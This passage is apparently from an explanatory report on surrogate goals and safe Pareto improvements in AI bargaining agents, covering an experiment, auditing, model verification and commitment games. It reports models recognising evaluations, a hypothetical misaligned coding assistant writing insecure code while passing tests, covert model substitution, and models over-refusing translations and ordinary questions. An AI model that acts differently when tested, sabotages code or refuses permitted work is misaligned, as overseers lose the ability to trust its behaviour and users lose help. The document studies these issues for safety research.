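That example closely resembles a threat to burn money. An agent that relies on the simple surrogate-goal prompt therefore reads conflicting instructions, although the surrogate-goal prompt says that it takes precedence. This conflict may explain some of the simple prompt's poor results. The three-step agent avoids the conflict because the threat it finally answers would actually hurt the user.

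### Measuring the gap

The main test compares how often the changed model gives in to a surrogate threat with how often the unchanged model gave in to the original one. The unchanged model is the baseline because fine-tuning could make a model give in less often to both kinds of threat by the same amount. This test would detect that change, but comparing the changed model's responses to the two threats would not.

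For each scenario, the researchers wanted the square of the difference between the two probabilities. They had to estimate each probability from only 20 answers, and chance alone makes the samples differ. If a model has exactly a 50 percent chance of giving in to either threat, the squared difference between two samples of 20 averages 0.025, which would look like a gap of about 16 percentage points when there is none.

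They correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise in each sample. With *n* answers per threat and observed concession rates *x* and *y*, the estimate for one scenario is

(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose a model gives in to the surrogate threat 12 times out of 20 and gave in to the original threat 10 out of 20. The squared difference between the two rates is 0.1² = 0.01. The noise terms are 0.6 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.0126 and 0.5 × 0.5 / 19 = 0.0132. The estimate is therefore 0.01 − 0.0126 − 0.0132 ≈ −0.016.

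An estimate of a squared difference can be negative, even though the true value can't be. A negative estimate means the two samples differ by less than chance alone would usually produce. The researchers didn't round these estimates up to zero, because that would have made the average over many scenarios too high. Without rounding, the estimates that are too low balance those that are too high, so the average is right in expectation.

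An average near zero is good news, but it leaves room for several kinds of failure.

The sample may be too small to show a gap. If every concession rate were near 50 percent, the average over 101 scenarios would have a standard error of about 0.0035, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a typical gap of about 8 percentage points. The main fine-tuning tests used only 32 scenarios because the other 69 went into training. For those tests, the same calculation gives about 11 points. The uncertainty is smaller if the models nearly always or nearly never give in to many of the threats, since those answers vary less.

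The average difference can also be small when the error in a single scenario is large. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points. But the same average could come from 100 scenarios with a perfect match and one with a gap of 32 percentage points.

Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so giving in too often adds as much to the measure as giving in too rarely by the same amount. The direction matters a great deal to a threatener. In the firm and rival example, the agent gives in to advertising threats 60 percent of the time, and the rival averages $80. If the agent gives in to burning threats only 57 percent of the time, the rival averages $71 from them and goes back to advertising threats. If it gives in 63 percent of the time, the rival averages $89 and has more reason to threaten the firm than before.

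Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel out when the rival can choose which threat to make. Suppose the agent is 3 points too soft in half of all situations and 3 points too stubborn in the other half. A rival that knows which is which will threaten to burn money in the first half and to run advertisements in the second. It then gets $84.50 on average, and the firm still faces the original threat half the time.

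### How the methods compared

The table below sums up the results. The percentages for money-burning without a threat are the researchers' rough conversions from squared differences.

| Test | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats get the response that original threats got before | Much worse than the other methods | Best | Close second |
| Responses to original threats stay the same | Poor | Very good | Very good |
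| The agent doesn't yield more to pointless threats | Varies between models | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money may burn but nobody is making a threat | Just over 5%, or more than 10% without written reasoning | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Scores on capability tests | Large drops for some models | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it does nearly as well as fine-tuning on surrogate threats and has the fewest side effects. When the detection step finds no surrogate threat, the agent handles the text exactly as it would without a surrogate goal, so side effects can only come from false alarms.

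The comparison between fine-tuning and the three steps is less direct than it looks in the table. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats, so they had valid three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. They greyed out those results in their figures. The evidence for the three-step method comes mainly from other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

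Refusals are a separate problem. GPT-3.5 may well have refused most often when the original threat was violent or illegal, so the remaining 55 scenarios could be the milder ones. In the experiment, the researchers could retry a refused request up to 20 times per sample. An agent in a real negotiation could also retry, but if it never got a translation, it would have no answer to match. A developer might fix this by fine-tuning a model for translation or by using a different model for that step, since the three steps don't all need the same one.

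The researchers tested whether the agents would pursue the surrogate goal when nobody was threatening them. They created 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for some other reason. In 950 of them the fire would be accidental, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. Some scenarios are deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire is "threatening" a house full of cash. The researchers measured how much each method changed the agent's willingness to step in.

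The simple prompt included an explicit instruction to disregard the surrogate goal in these cases, yet the model's behaviour still shifted by just over 5 percent. Without written reasoning the shift exceeded 10 percent, which the researchers think would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Fine-tuned models, which also received the simple prompt in this test, did slightly worse than the prompt alone. One likely reason is that all their training examples contained threats of some kind, so they were never trained to disregard the surrogate goal in an ordinary fire.

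The capability tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt badly hurt Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't hurt the scores of GPT-4, which was about as capable. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong model will score as well with the prompt as without it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the methods changed what the models said about their values and attitudes. They selected 22 traits, such as a desire for powerful positions, and asked the models to agree or disagree with 100 statements about each. The models' answers hardly changed, and with the three-step method they reliably stayed the same. But the models refused so often that only 197 of the 2,200 statements had valid answers from every combination of model and method. Forty-five of those were about deference to experts,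 and none were about a desire for wealth. The results are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate goal leaves an agent's other values alone.

### Easier than real bargaining

Every surrogate threat in the experiment has an obvious original counterpart, so the translation step rarely has to work out what the threatener would otherwise have done. The description of David's situation, for instance, already mentions, before ScamCo makes any threat, what spreading rumours would cost the company. A real threatener who has switched to burning money may never mention the alternative. The agent would then have to guess it, and two reasonable guesses could call for very different concession rates.

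The models could only give in or refuse, so their response to the translated threat also worked as a response to the surrogate one. If the agent could also contact the police, it would need a fourth step to translate its response back into one that fits the burning threat. Without that step, it might report ScamCo for rumours that ScamCo never threatened to spread.

A longer negotiation would make it harder to keep the contexts separate. The responding model has to keep treating the rumours as true, so the code around it would need to translate every later message that mentions burning money, and keep those translations consistent. A single untranslated message could reveal to the model that the threat was harmless. The researchers mention negotiations with several steps as a problem for future work and expect the difficulties to be mainly technical.

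Concession equivalence is supposed to hold for any demand, but the reported results use one fixed set of figures per scenario. The dataset allows for other amounts, aggressive or veiled threats, and threateners who argue that the target really should care about burning money. None of the reported results use these options. An agent could therefore do well in the experiment and still respond wrongly when ScamCo asks for half as much or only hints at burning money.

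### Newer models

The models in the experiment were old by the time the paper appeared. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024. Later models would probably detect and translate threats more reliably, and some might manage with a prompt alone, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with them.

Research on newer models has focused instead on whether they understand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and would choose to use them. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its 2026 agenda that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. It calls this finding anecdotal and adds that models do help with some conceptual tasks.

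The agenda describes the errors that its planned tests are meant to detect. A model might be unable to tell whether a proposal is an SPI, even when given a definition. It might understand the definition but refuse to use an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives. It might treat a disputed question in the theory as settled. It might commit in a high-stakes negotiation without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

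These tests had made only modest progress by the middle of 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and a benchmark of reasoning about SPIs that was still being built. It gives no results for either, and says very limited capacity is holding the work back. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026), who leads the organisation's research on SPIs, describes a workflow for the tests and what he would count as an unambiguous failure.

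A model that reasons badly about SPIs can still be used in an agent with a working surrogate goal. In the three-step method, the responding model needs no knowledge of the idea, and the other two steps only require the model to recognise a threat and rewrite it. Poor understanding matters more if the agent relies on a single prompt or has to decide for itself whether to adopt a surrogate goal.

### What a developer can learn

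A developer can run the same kind of test to see how closely its agent matches the agent's own earlier behaviour on the threats in the test set. With the three-step method, the developer can also see where a mismatch comes from, because each step produces text that a person can read. By reading this text during the experiment, the researchers found that some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats, so they changed the prompt to specify real banknotes.

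The developer can then work out how an error would affect a negotiation. Suppose that the firm's detector misses one burning threat in 20, and that the agent refuses every threat it misses because burning money looks pointless. Its concession rate falls from 60 to 57 percent, and the rival's average result falls from $80 to $71. To make up for this with a cheaper surrogate threat, the agent would have to respond to the burning of about $79 as it responds to $100 of hostile advertising. Even with a detection rate of 95 percent, this example requires a cost ratio of about 1.26. Improving the detector would be better, since a larger discount strengthens the rival's position.

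The test set should contain threats unlike those in the training data. In one version of their experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues trained a model only on scenarios in which carrying out the original threat would be immoral, and tested it on scenarios in which doing so would cause only economic damage. A developer could likewise hold back a whole type of threat. The test set should also vary the demand within each scenario and include people trying to fool the detector. The researchers' detection prompt tells the model to disregard any instructions in the text it is analysing, but their main scenarios don't test whether this works against a determined opponent.

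The developer also has to repeat the test whenever the agent changes. A fine-tuned agent has learned to copy the concession rates it had when it was trained. If its owner later makes it more cautious about ordinary threats, its responses to surrogate threats may not change to match. In the three-step method, the same model with the same instructions answers both kinds of threat, so a change in how it bargains should affect both. But a new model may detect or translate threats differently, so the developer would have to measure those steps again.

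Even a perfect score shows only that an agent matches its baseline. How often the unchanged models gave in depended partly on the researchers' prompt, which told them when to yield. A firm could write a prompt that makes its agent much more stubborn, use that behaviour as the baseline, and still show a perfect match between responses to surrogate and original threats.

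## Giving the other side evidence it can trust

People mostly infer what an agent values from what it does. An agent that works hard to stay alive evidently values survival, as an end or a means. Baumann points out that this creates a problem for surrogate goals. A target wants its agent to behave as usual when nobody is making threats, so the agent should put no resources into the surrogate goal. But then a threatener sees plenty of evidence for the original goals and none for the surrogate, so it threatens the original goals. If evidence about values comes mainly from behaviour, a target can't have both credibility and non-interference.

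In their tests, Oesterheld and colleagues counted it as a fault if an agent became more eager to rescue banknotes from an ordinary fire. But a rival who saw this behavior would have had some reason to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal.

Baumann suggests two ways to make a surrogate goal believable. The agent can spend a little on the goal, which gives up some non-interference. Or the target can look for evidence that doesn't come from everyday behaviour, for instance by using an AI system whose goals are transparent to everyone.

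### Spending money on the goal

The firm could have its agent pay for a campaign against burning banknotes, but this would show only that the firm was willing to pay for it. A firm whose agent lacked the surrogate goal could pay for the same campaign, so the campaign wouldn't show what the agent does when a rival threatens to burn $100.

Spending more doesn't solve this. Suppose a target concedes to 40 percent of threats, each concession costs it $300, and an original threat does $500 of harm when the threatener carries it out. A sincere target has the surrogate goal and concedes to surrogate threats at the same rate. A pretender only claims to have the goal and would refuse every surrogate threat.

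| | Average loss per threat if nobody believes it | Average loss per threat if threateners believe it | Gain from being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere target | 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $500 = $420 | 0.4 × $300 = $120 | $300 |
| Pretender | $420 | $0 | $420 |

If a campaign costs both targets the same, the pretender will pay for any campaign that the sincere target would pay for. At $350 per expected threat, only the pretender would find the campaign worthwhile, so spending that much would suggest that the target is pretending. To tell the two apart, a threatener needs evidence that costs the sincere target less than $300 per expected threat and the pretender more than $420.

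### A record of past concessions

A pretender that refuses every surrogate threat will eventually be detected, because a sincere target that concedes 40 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of refusing its first six. Suppose threateners share information and go back to original threats against any target that refuses its first six surrogate threats. A pretender then gains 6 × $420 = $2,520 before they stop believing it. Over 20 threats, a sincere target gains about $5,800 on average, allowing for the chance that it refuses the first six and is mistaken for a pretender.

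In this situation, spending can work as evidence. A $3,000 campaign at the start would pay off for the sincere target but not for the pretender, who won't be believed for long enough to earn the money back.

A more careful pretender might concede to 30 percent of surrogate threats. It would still gain $330 per threat, compared with $300 for a sincere target, which concedes to 40 percent. If a concession is worth $300 to the threatener and carrying out a threat costs it $100, the threatener averages $20 per threat against the pretender and $60 against the sincere target. But it would need to see about 140 answered threats to tell the two apart with a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing a sincere target and a 20 percent risk of missing a pretender, and few firms will ever receive that many.

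A record is also expensive, since each real concession costs the target $300. A dishonest target could fake a record for less by having a friendly company threaten to burn money, conceding in public, and getting the money back in private. Even a genuine record describes the agent that made those concessions, and the firm may have replaced that agent since.

### Announcing the goal, and the temptation to hide it

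Announcing a surrogate goal is weak evidence of having one, because a pretender can make the same announcement just as easily. The announcement is still necessary, since a threatener can't threaten a goal it doesn't know about. It is also useful for verification, so that anyone who wants to check the agent knows what to look for.

Given the figures above, Baumann's advice to announce the goal before adopting it makes sense from the agent's side. Before adopting the goal, the agent doesn't mind a surrogate threat being carried out, so it gains $300 per threat from being believed. Afterward, it minds that outcome as much as $500 of real harm. By its own standards it then loses $420 per threat on average, whichever goal the threatener targets, so it gains nothing by telling people.

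Disclosing the surrogate goal may even hurt the agent. If burning money is legally safer than running a smear campaign, the disclosure could attract threateners who would otherwise have left the agent alone. The agent's gain from secrecy depends on how many extra threats disclosure would bring, because a surrogate threat that merely replaces an original one leaves the agent no worse off.

An agent that keeps its old preferences but follows a rule for answering surrogate threats has no such reason for secrecy. It still regards burned money as harmless, so it wants threateners to know about the rule. But when a surrogate threat arrives, it has the same reason as the pretender to break the rule and refuse.

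The firm never comes to care about burned money, so it wants the goal known both before and after the change. It should therefore publish the goal rather than leave that to the agent. Baumann also suggests giving an AI system its surrogate goal from the start. The developer then has to announce the goal, because no earlier version of the agent exists to do so.

### An auditor's tests

An outside auditor can collect evidence in a few days that a public record would take decades to provide. The auditor can send the agent thousands of original and surrogate threats in matched pairs, like those of Oesterheld and colleagues. It can keep these threats secret so that the firm can't train the agent on them. The firm has to pay for the audit and give the auditor access to the agent, including the version from before the change, so the threatener has to trust that the payment hasn't influenced the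 result.

A firm could also cheat by building an agent that recognises tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, cite the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. They also cite HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update.

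In their example, a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not they were tests, passing 1,000 tests would cut the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell when it is being tested will pass all 1,000 and misbehave later, so the odds stay even. Similarly, a pretender's agent could concede to 40 percent of the auditor's threats and refuse all of the rival's.

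Current language models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50 percent. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. The study did not measure whether models act on the distinction.

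Some evaluators already treat this as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

A test for a surrogate goal can mislead in either direction if the agent recognises it. An agent whose principal is faking the goal would concede to look sincere, while an agent that really had the goal might refuse, to hide that it can be threatened this way.

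An auditor could make its tests harder to recognise by posing as an ordinary rival in a live negotiation and returning any concession afterwards. The agent might still be suspicious, since hardly anyone threatens to burn money. This doesn't undermine the test if the agent is equally suspicious of real threats. An agent that can't tell a test from a real threat has to respond to both in the same way, so the test shows what a real threatener can expect.

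### Checking which agent is in use

Even a perfect audit is useless to the rival if the agent it negotiates with isn't the one that was audited. Buyers of AI services have a similar problem, because a provider can advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. To test whether a customer could detect this, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the output of four well-known models from the output of compressed versions of the same models. The classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model for its name didn't help much either, since a provider can instruct the model to give a false one.

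A provider of hosted models can cheat by detecting queries that seem to come from an auditor and sending only those to the genuine model. A firm that only pretends to have a surrogate goal could likewise route the auditor's threats to a sincere agent and everyone else's to a stubborn one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor secret material for identifying the model from the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see.

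Other methods produce technical proof of what is running:

- Some chips can sign a statement about the software loaded on them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the verifier must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain processors.
- A verifier can run the model again and compare the results. To do so it needs the model's parameters, the full text the model received and the random seed, which a company selling access to a closed model doesn't hand out. A firm might share them with an auditor in confidence.
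- The firm can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. In the scheme described in *NanoZK* (2026), an auditor sends an input and gets back the output with a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof keeps the parameters secret.

Cryptographic proofs of this last kind are still far from practical for large models. *NanoZK* reports measurements only for small components, and its figures for a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, are projections. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and estimates that the extra computation for the most advanced models is orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. Existing proofs also cover a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the real model sometimes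 gives a different answer, in which case an honest provider can't produce a proof.

Lighter schemes add much less running time. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a tag to the computation, and the tag becomes invalid if someone tampers with the computation. For LLaMA2, an older open model, this added less than 1 percent to the running time.

All these methods show which program produced an answer, but not how that program will respond to a threat it hasn't yet received. A rival with perfect proof would know that it faces the agent the auditor tested, so the test results would apply to its own negotiation. But if the rival made an unusual demand or only hinted at burning money, it would still have to guess how well those results predicted the agent's response. An expert can sometimes read a simple program's code and work out its response to every possible input,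 but nobody can look up a language model's concession rate in its parameters.

The three-step agent from the April 2026 experiment is easier to vouch for, because its design ensures equal treatment of any threat it detects and translates correctly, even one nobody has tested. The auditor can so concentrate on the detection and translation steps. But the proof of what is running has to cover the model, the prompts and the surrounding code, since one sentence added to a prompt could make the agent refuse everything.

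### Who pays for an inspection

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to find out in advance what another will do. In its main example, a saver considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses everything and the company gains $150,000. She expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank.

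Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. This makes possible a better equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone). The company supplies a cheating AI 7 percent of the time. The saver checks the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

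If the check cost only $1,000, she would check just as often, but the company would cheat only 1 percent of the time. The authors prove that when lack of trust in the player being checked is the only obstacle to cooperation, a cheap enough check always creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The old outcome, in which the saver stays away, may still be possible.

A threatener has less reason than the saver to pay for a check, because it can always make the original threat. With the figures used above for the threatener, it averages $60 from the original threat. It averages the same from a surrogate threat against a sincere target, if that threat costs the same to carry out. The threatener therefore gains nothing by learning that the target is sincere, and won't pay even $7 to find out.

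The target can offer a discount to cover the cost of an inspection. Suppose the threatener is 80 percent sure that the target is sincere, and an inspection costs $7. Inspecting is then worthwhile if the surrogate threat costs no more than about $85 to carry out, which is a cost ratio of about 1.17. Without an inspection, a threatener with the same doubts would need a ratio of about 1.89, so a fairly cheap inspection would save the target most of the discount.

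But a discount gives the target room to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies inspections that reveal an agent's probabilities but not its actual choice. A company whose AI cooperates 100 percent of the time will be tempted to lower this to 99 percent, because the customer will still trust it. The same reasoning applies at 99 percent and at each lower level, until the customer gains so little that inspecting is no longer worthwhile. In the basic trust game, the customer then refuses to deal with the company, as she would have done without inspections. The paper proves that this kind of inspection can't create an equilibrium better for both sides if the inspected player acts after seeing the other's move, as a target does when it answers a threat.

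In the example with the $85 surrogate threat, the target could lower its concession rate from 40 to about 38 percent before the threatener would go back to the original threat. The threatener would then have paid $7 to inspect and ended up with the same $60 as before. If it expected this, it wouldn't inspect.

The target can avoid the problem by paying for the inspection and keeping the cost ratio barely above 1. Even a small cut in the concession rate would then make the threatener return to the original threat. This works only if the inspection is accurate, and Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues warn that a player paid to inspect will be tempted to skimp on the inspection and keep the money saved.

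### Inspections that reveal too much

A very good inspection could change the bargain. If the threatener could predict exactly when the target would concede, it would make threats only at those times. It would average 0.4 × $300 = $120 instead of $60 and would never have to carry out a threat. The target would avoid the $500 harm without a surrogate goal, but threatening it would be twice as profitable. So the threatener should be able to learn how often the target concedes, but not whether it will concede this time.

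Inspection can also expose information unrelated to the surrogate goal. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two business partners, one of whom protects their profits with a password. If the other could simulate that partner and learn the password, he would steal the money. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to go into business, leaving both worse off. A firm that let a rival run a copy of its agent might likewise reveal its trade secrets and the lowest offer it would accept. An auditor that reported only the concession rates would reveal much less.

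### Leaving the decision to the agent

Even if the rival trusts the agent, it may worry that the firm will overrule the agent and refuse. The firm could remove this worry by handing the whole negotiation to the agent and giving up the power to intervene.

The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the open question of whether this could also spare the target from proving how it would have bargained in other circumstances, since the other side could verify the change to the agent's goals instead.

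Full delegation is risky because the firm can't step in if the agent misreads a threat or concedes too much. The firm could also fake it. An employee might secretly be able to cancel the agent's payments, or a spending limit might block any large concession, so the rival would need to check the firm's contracts and payment systems as well as the agent.

Verifying the change of goal is difficult. For a language model, it currently means proving which program is running and testing how that program behaves, with the limits described above. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that showing that a representative acts on altered goals seems to require a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. They think this isn't feasible when the people with a stake in the outcome decide in their own heads. They therefore study promises that others can check just by watching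 how the game is played.

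## Commitments that can be checked after the game

The conflict between the two countries that both want an oil-rich desert, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Demand Game, shows what such promises have to replace. Each country either demands the desert or refrains, and either raises an army or doesn't. The first number in each cell is the row country's payoff.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader only | Refrain, no army |
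|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader only** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. Left to themselves, the commissions would choose among the four cells at the top left, one of which is war. (The shorter conference version by Oesterheld and Conitzer puts the war at −5, which doesn't affect the argument.)

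The parliaments' joint instructions rule out armies and score a clash between leaders as −3, which leaves each commission with the bottom-right cells, scored like the top-left ones. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, then by default they would fight one time in 16 and each country would average 0.75. Under the new instructions each country would average 1, and the parliaments don't need to know any of these figures.

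Each country's instructions have to depend on the other's, because a country that kept its army while the other disarmed would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an instruction of the form "if the other side's instruction is analogous to this one, play the new game; otherwise demand with an army".

It is harder to verify that the commissions have adopted the new scores. Suppose one commission secretly keeps valuing a clash of leaders at its true worth of 1. Demanding then beats refraining whatever the other side does, so that commission always demands, while the other still dreads a clash and has reason to back down. An observer sees only a leader making a demand, which the agreement allows. The parliaments could pay their commissions according to the altered scores, but that works only if commission members care more about their pay than about the desert.

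### Two assumptions about how people play

The commissions must treat the new game like the old one for the countries to be sure of not losing. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions.

The first assumption is that nobody plays a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't change how players choose among the rest. An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever everyone else does. Deleting one action can make another dominated, so the deletion may take several rounds. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play the game repeatedly.

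The second assumption is that people play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoff *v* in one game corresponds to *mv* + *b* in the other, where *m* and *b* are constants that may differ between players and *m* is positive. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change which outcomes a player prefers or which gambles it would take. The assumption applies only to games with no dominated actions left.

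An obvious objection is that people often settle on an option because its name or setting makes it stand out. A commission might be bolder about speeches than about tanks even if its instructions score them the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any such context belongs in the description of the game, so two games with different contexts may not count as having the same structure. This preserves the assumption, but it may then apply to fewer real conflicts than one would expect from the payoff tables.

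To show that the two assumptions are at least compatible, they imagine representatives who each have a book with one page for every possible structure. A representative deletes the dominated actions, finds the page for the structure that remains and follows the instructions there. These representatives satisfy both assumptions, and their principals never need to know what is in the book.

Anyone who can choose which game other people will play can use the same reasoning. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) compare three versions of Chicken. Deleting a dominated action turns the first into the second, and replacing every payoff *x* with 2*x* + 4 turns the second into the third. Every outcome of the third is better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the first, so someone who wants both players to do well should choose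 the third, even without knowing who will swerve. They prove that for assumptions like these, chaining such comparisons finds every safe improvement the assumptions imply, but for arbitrary assumptions it can miss some.

### Promising not to do something

Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep both assumptions but leave the players' goals unchanged. The players can play the changed game themselves. They make only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching the game. A court can enforce such a promise as a contract, and a player that breaks it can lose its reputation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think outsiders could hardly enforce any other kind.

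The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Temptation Game shows how it can help. In terms of their story about two robots sharing a resource, the first robot can steal from the resource or use it properly, and the second can control access tightly or leave it open. Stealing is better for the first robot whatever the second does, so the second controls access, and their payoffs are 1 and 2 respectively. If the first side gives up stealing, the second does best by leaving access open, and both get 4. An observer only has to check that nobody stole. The second side could take a breach to court or tighten access next time.

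Disarmament wouldn't solve the two countries' problem. If both gave up their armies but kept their real preferences, they would lose the altered scores that kept the commissions cautious. Both would send a leader to demand the desert, and each would get 1. A country that expected the other to yield was counting on 2, so it wouldn't sign.

A suitable disarmament may be hard to find even when one exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

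### Playing with tokens first

In a token game, the players announce actions and then do what they had promised to do for that combination of announcements. They first commit to a real action, lottery or payment for every combination of words they could write. Each player then writes a word on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words affect the outcome only through these commitments.

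Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this in their 2026 paper with Chicken with Concede, in which the second player has an extra option:

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by the first assumption it never concedes. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can share that total if they can commit to payments. They agree that every original payoff *v* will become 0.5*v* + 2.5:

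| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The first dares, the second concedes (8, 0), and the first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes (8, 0), and the first pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes (8, 0), and the first pays 4 |
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both really dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |

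The lottery gives each player 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 on average. Because the same formula produces all the new payoffs, the token game has the same structure as ordinary Chicken. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six in both games. Each player's average payoff rises from about 2.67 in the original game to 3.83 in the token game. A player who is sure of winning has no reason to object either, since it still gets 5.

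The agreement must keep some risk of a crash, because players who keep their own goals need a real loss to deter them from announcing "dare". Suppose they agreed instead that two announcements of "dare" would earn them 4 each. Announcing "dare" would then be better whatever the other player did, so both would announce it and get 4, and a player who had expected to win 5 would refuse the deal. An agent with a surrogate goal can be deterred without a real loss, because it still tries to avoid an outcome that no longer hurts its principal.

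An observer has to check the announcements, the lottery draw, and the actions and payments that follow. Public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss can make the draw verifiable. The payments are easy to enforce, because the second player would sue for its 3, or a third party could hold the money in advance. The crash is harder to enforce, because when the lottery requires both players to really dare, both would rather not, and neither has a reason to complain to a court. If they foresee this, announcing "dare" becomes safer. So the promise to crash probably needs an enforcer that the players can't call off.

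Token games can also work without payments, as in the example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each sends either its navy or a diplomatic announcement. The token game turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so a naval war worth −10 to each side should become −4. The paper lists −5.5, which comes from a lottery with a 5/8 chance of war. An equal chance of war and of joint control gives the correct −4. With −5.5, the two games no longer have the same structure, and in the equilibrium where both countries randomise, each would send its navy about 19 percent of the time instead of 23 percent.

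Lotteries also make the promises harder to keep. A country that wins in the seaway's token game gets 5 only on average, from a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1. If it draws the −1, it has a strong incentive to back out. Assigning a single definite result to each token-game outcome avoids this problem but allows far fewer improvements.

### Acting on a revealed default

If all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done without an agreement, they can replace the bad outcomes and leave the rest unchanged. The two countries could agree that whenever their commissions would have gone to war, both will refrain instead and get 1 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an improvement exists whenever at least one outcome that could really occur is worse than it needs to be. This approach doesn't need the second assumption, because nobody has to guess how people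 would play a different game.

Requiring players to reveal their defaults is demanding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player known to copy a public figure's strategy or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. An observer or a court could then compare the recommendation, the promised replacement and what the player did. Most players have no such public source for their decisions. They would have to report their own intentions, and a country that knows its war will be called off has a motive to report more aggressive intentions than it has.

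Computer programs that can read each other's code are a more natural fit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, describes programs that first work out what their default versions would have done. If the result would be inefficient, they switch to an outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for none. The paper calls this procedure renegotiation.

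### Burning, paying and betting

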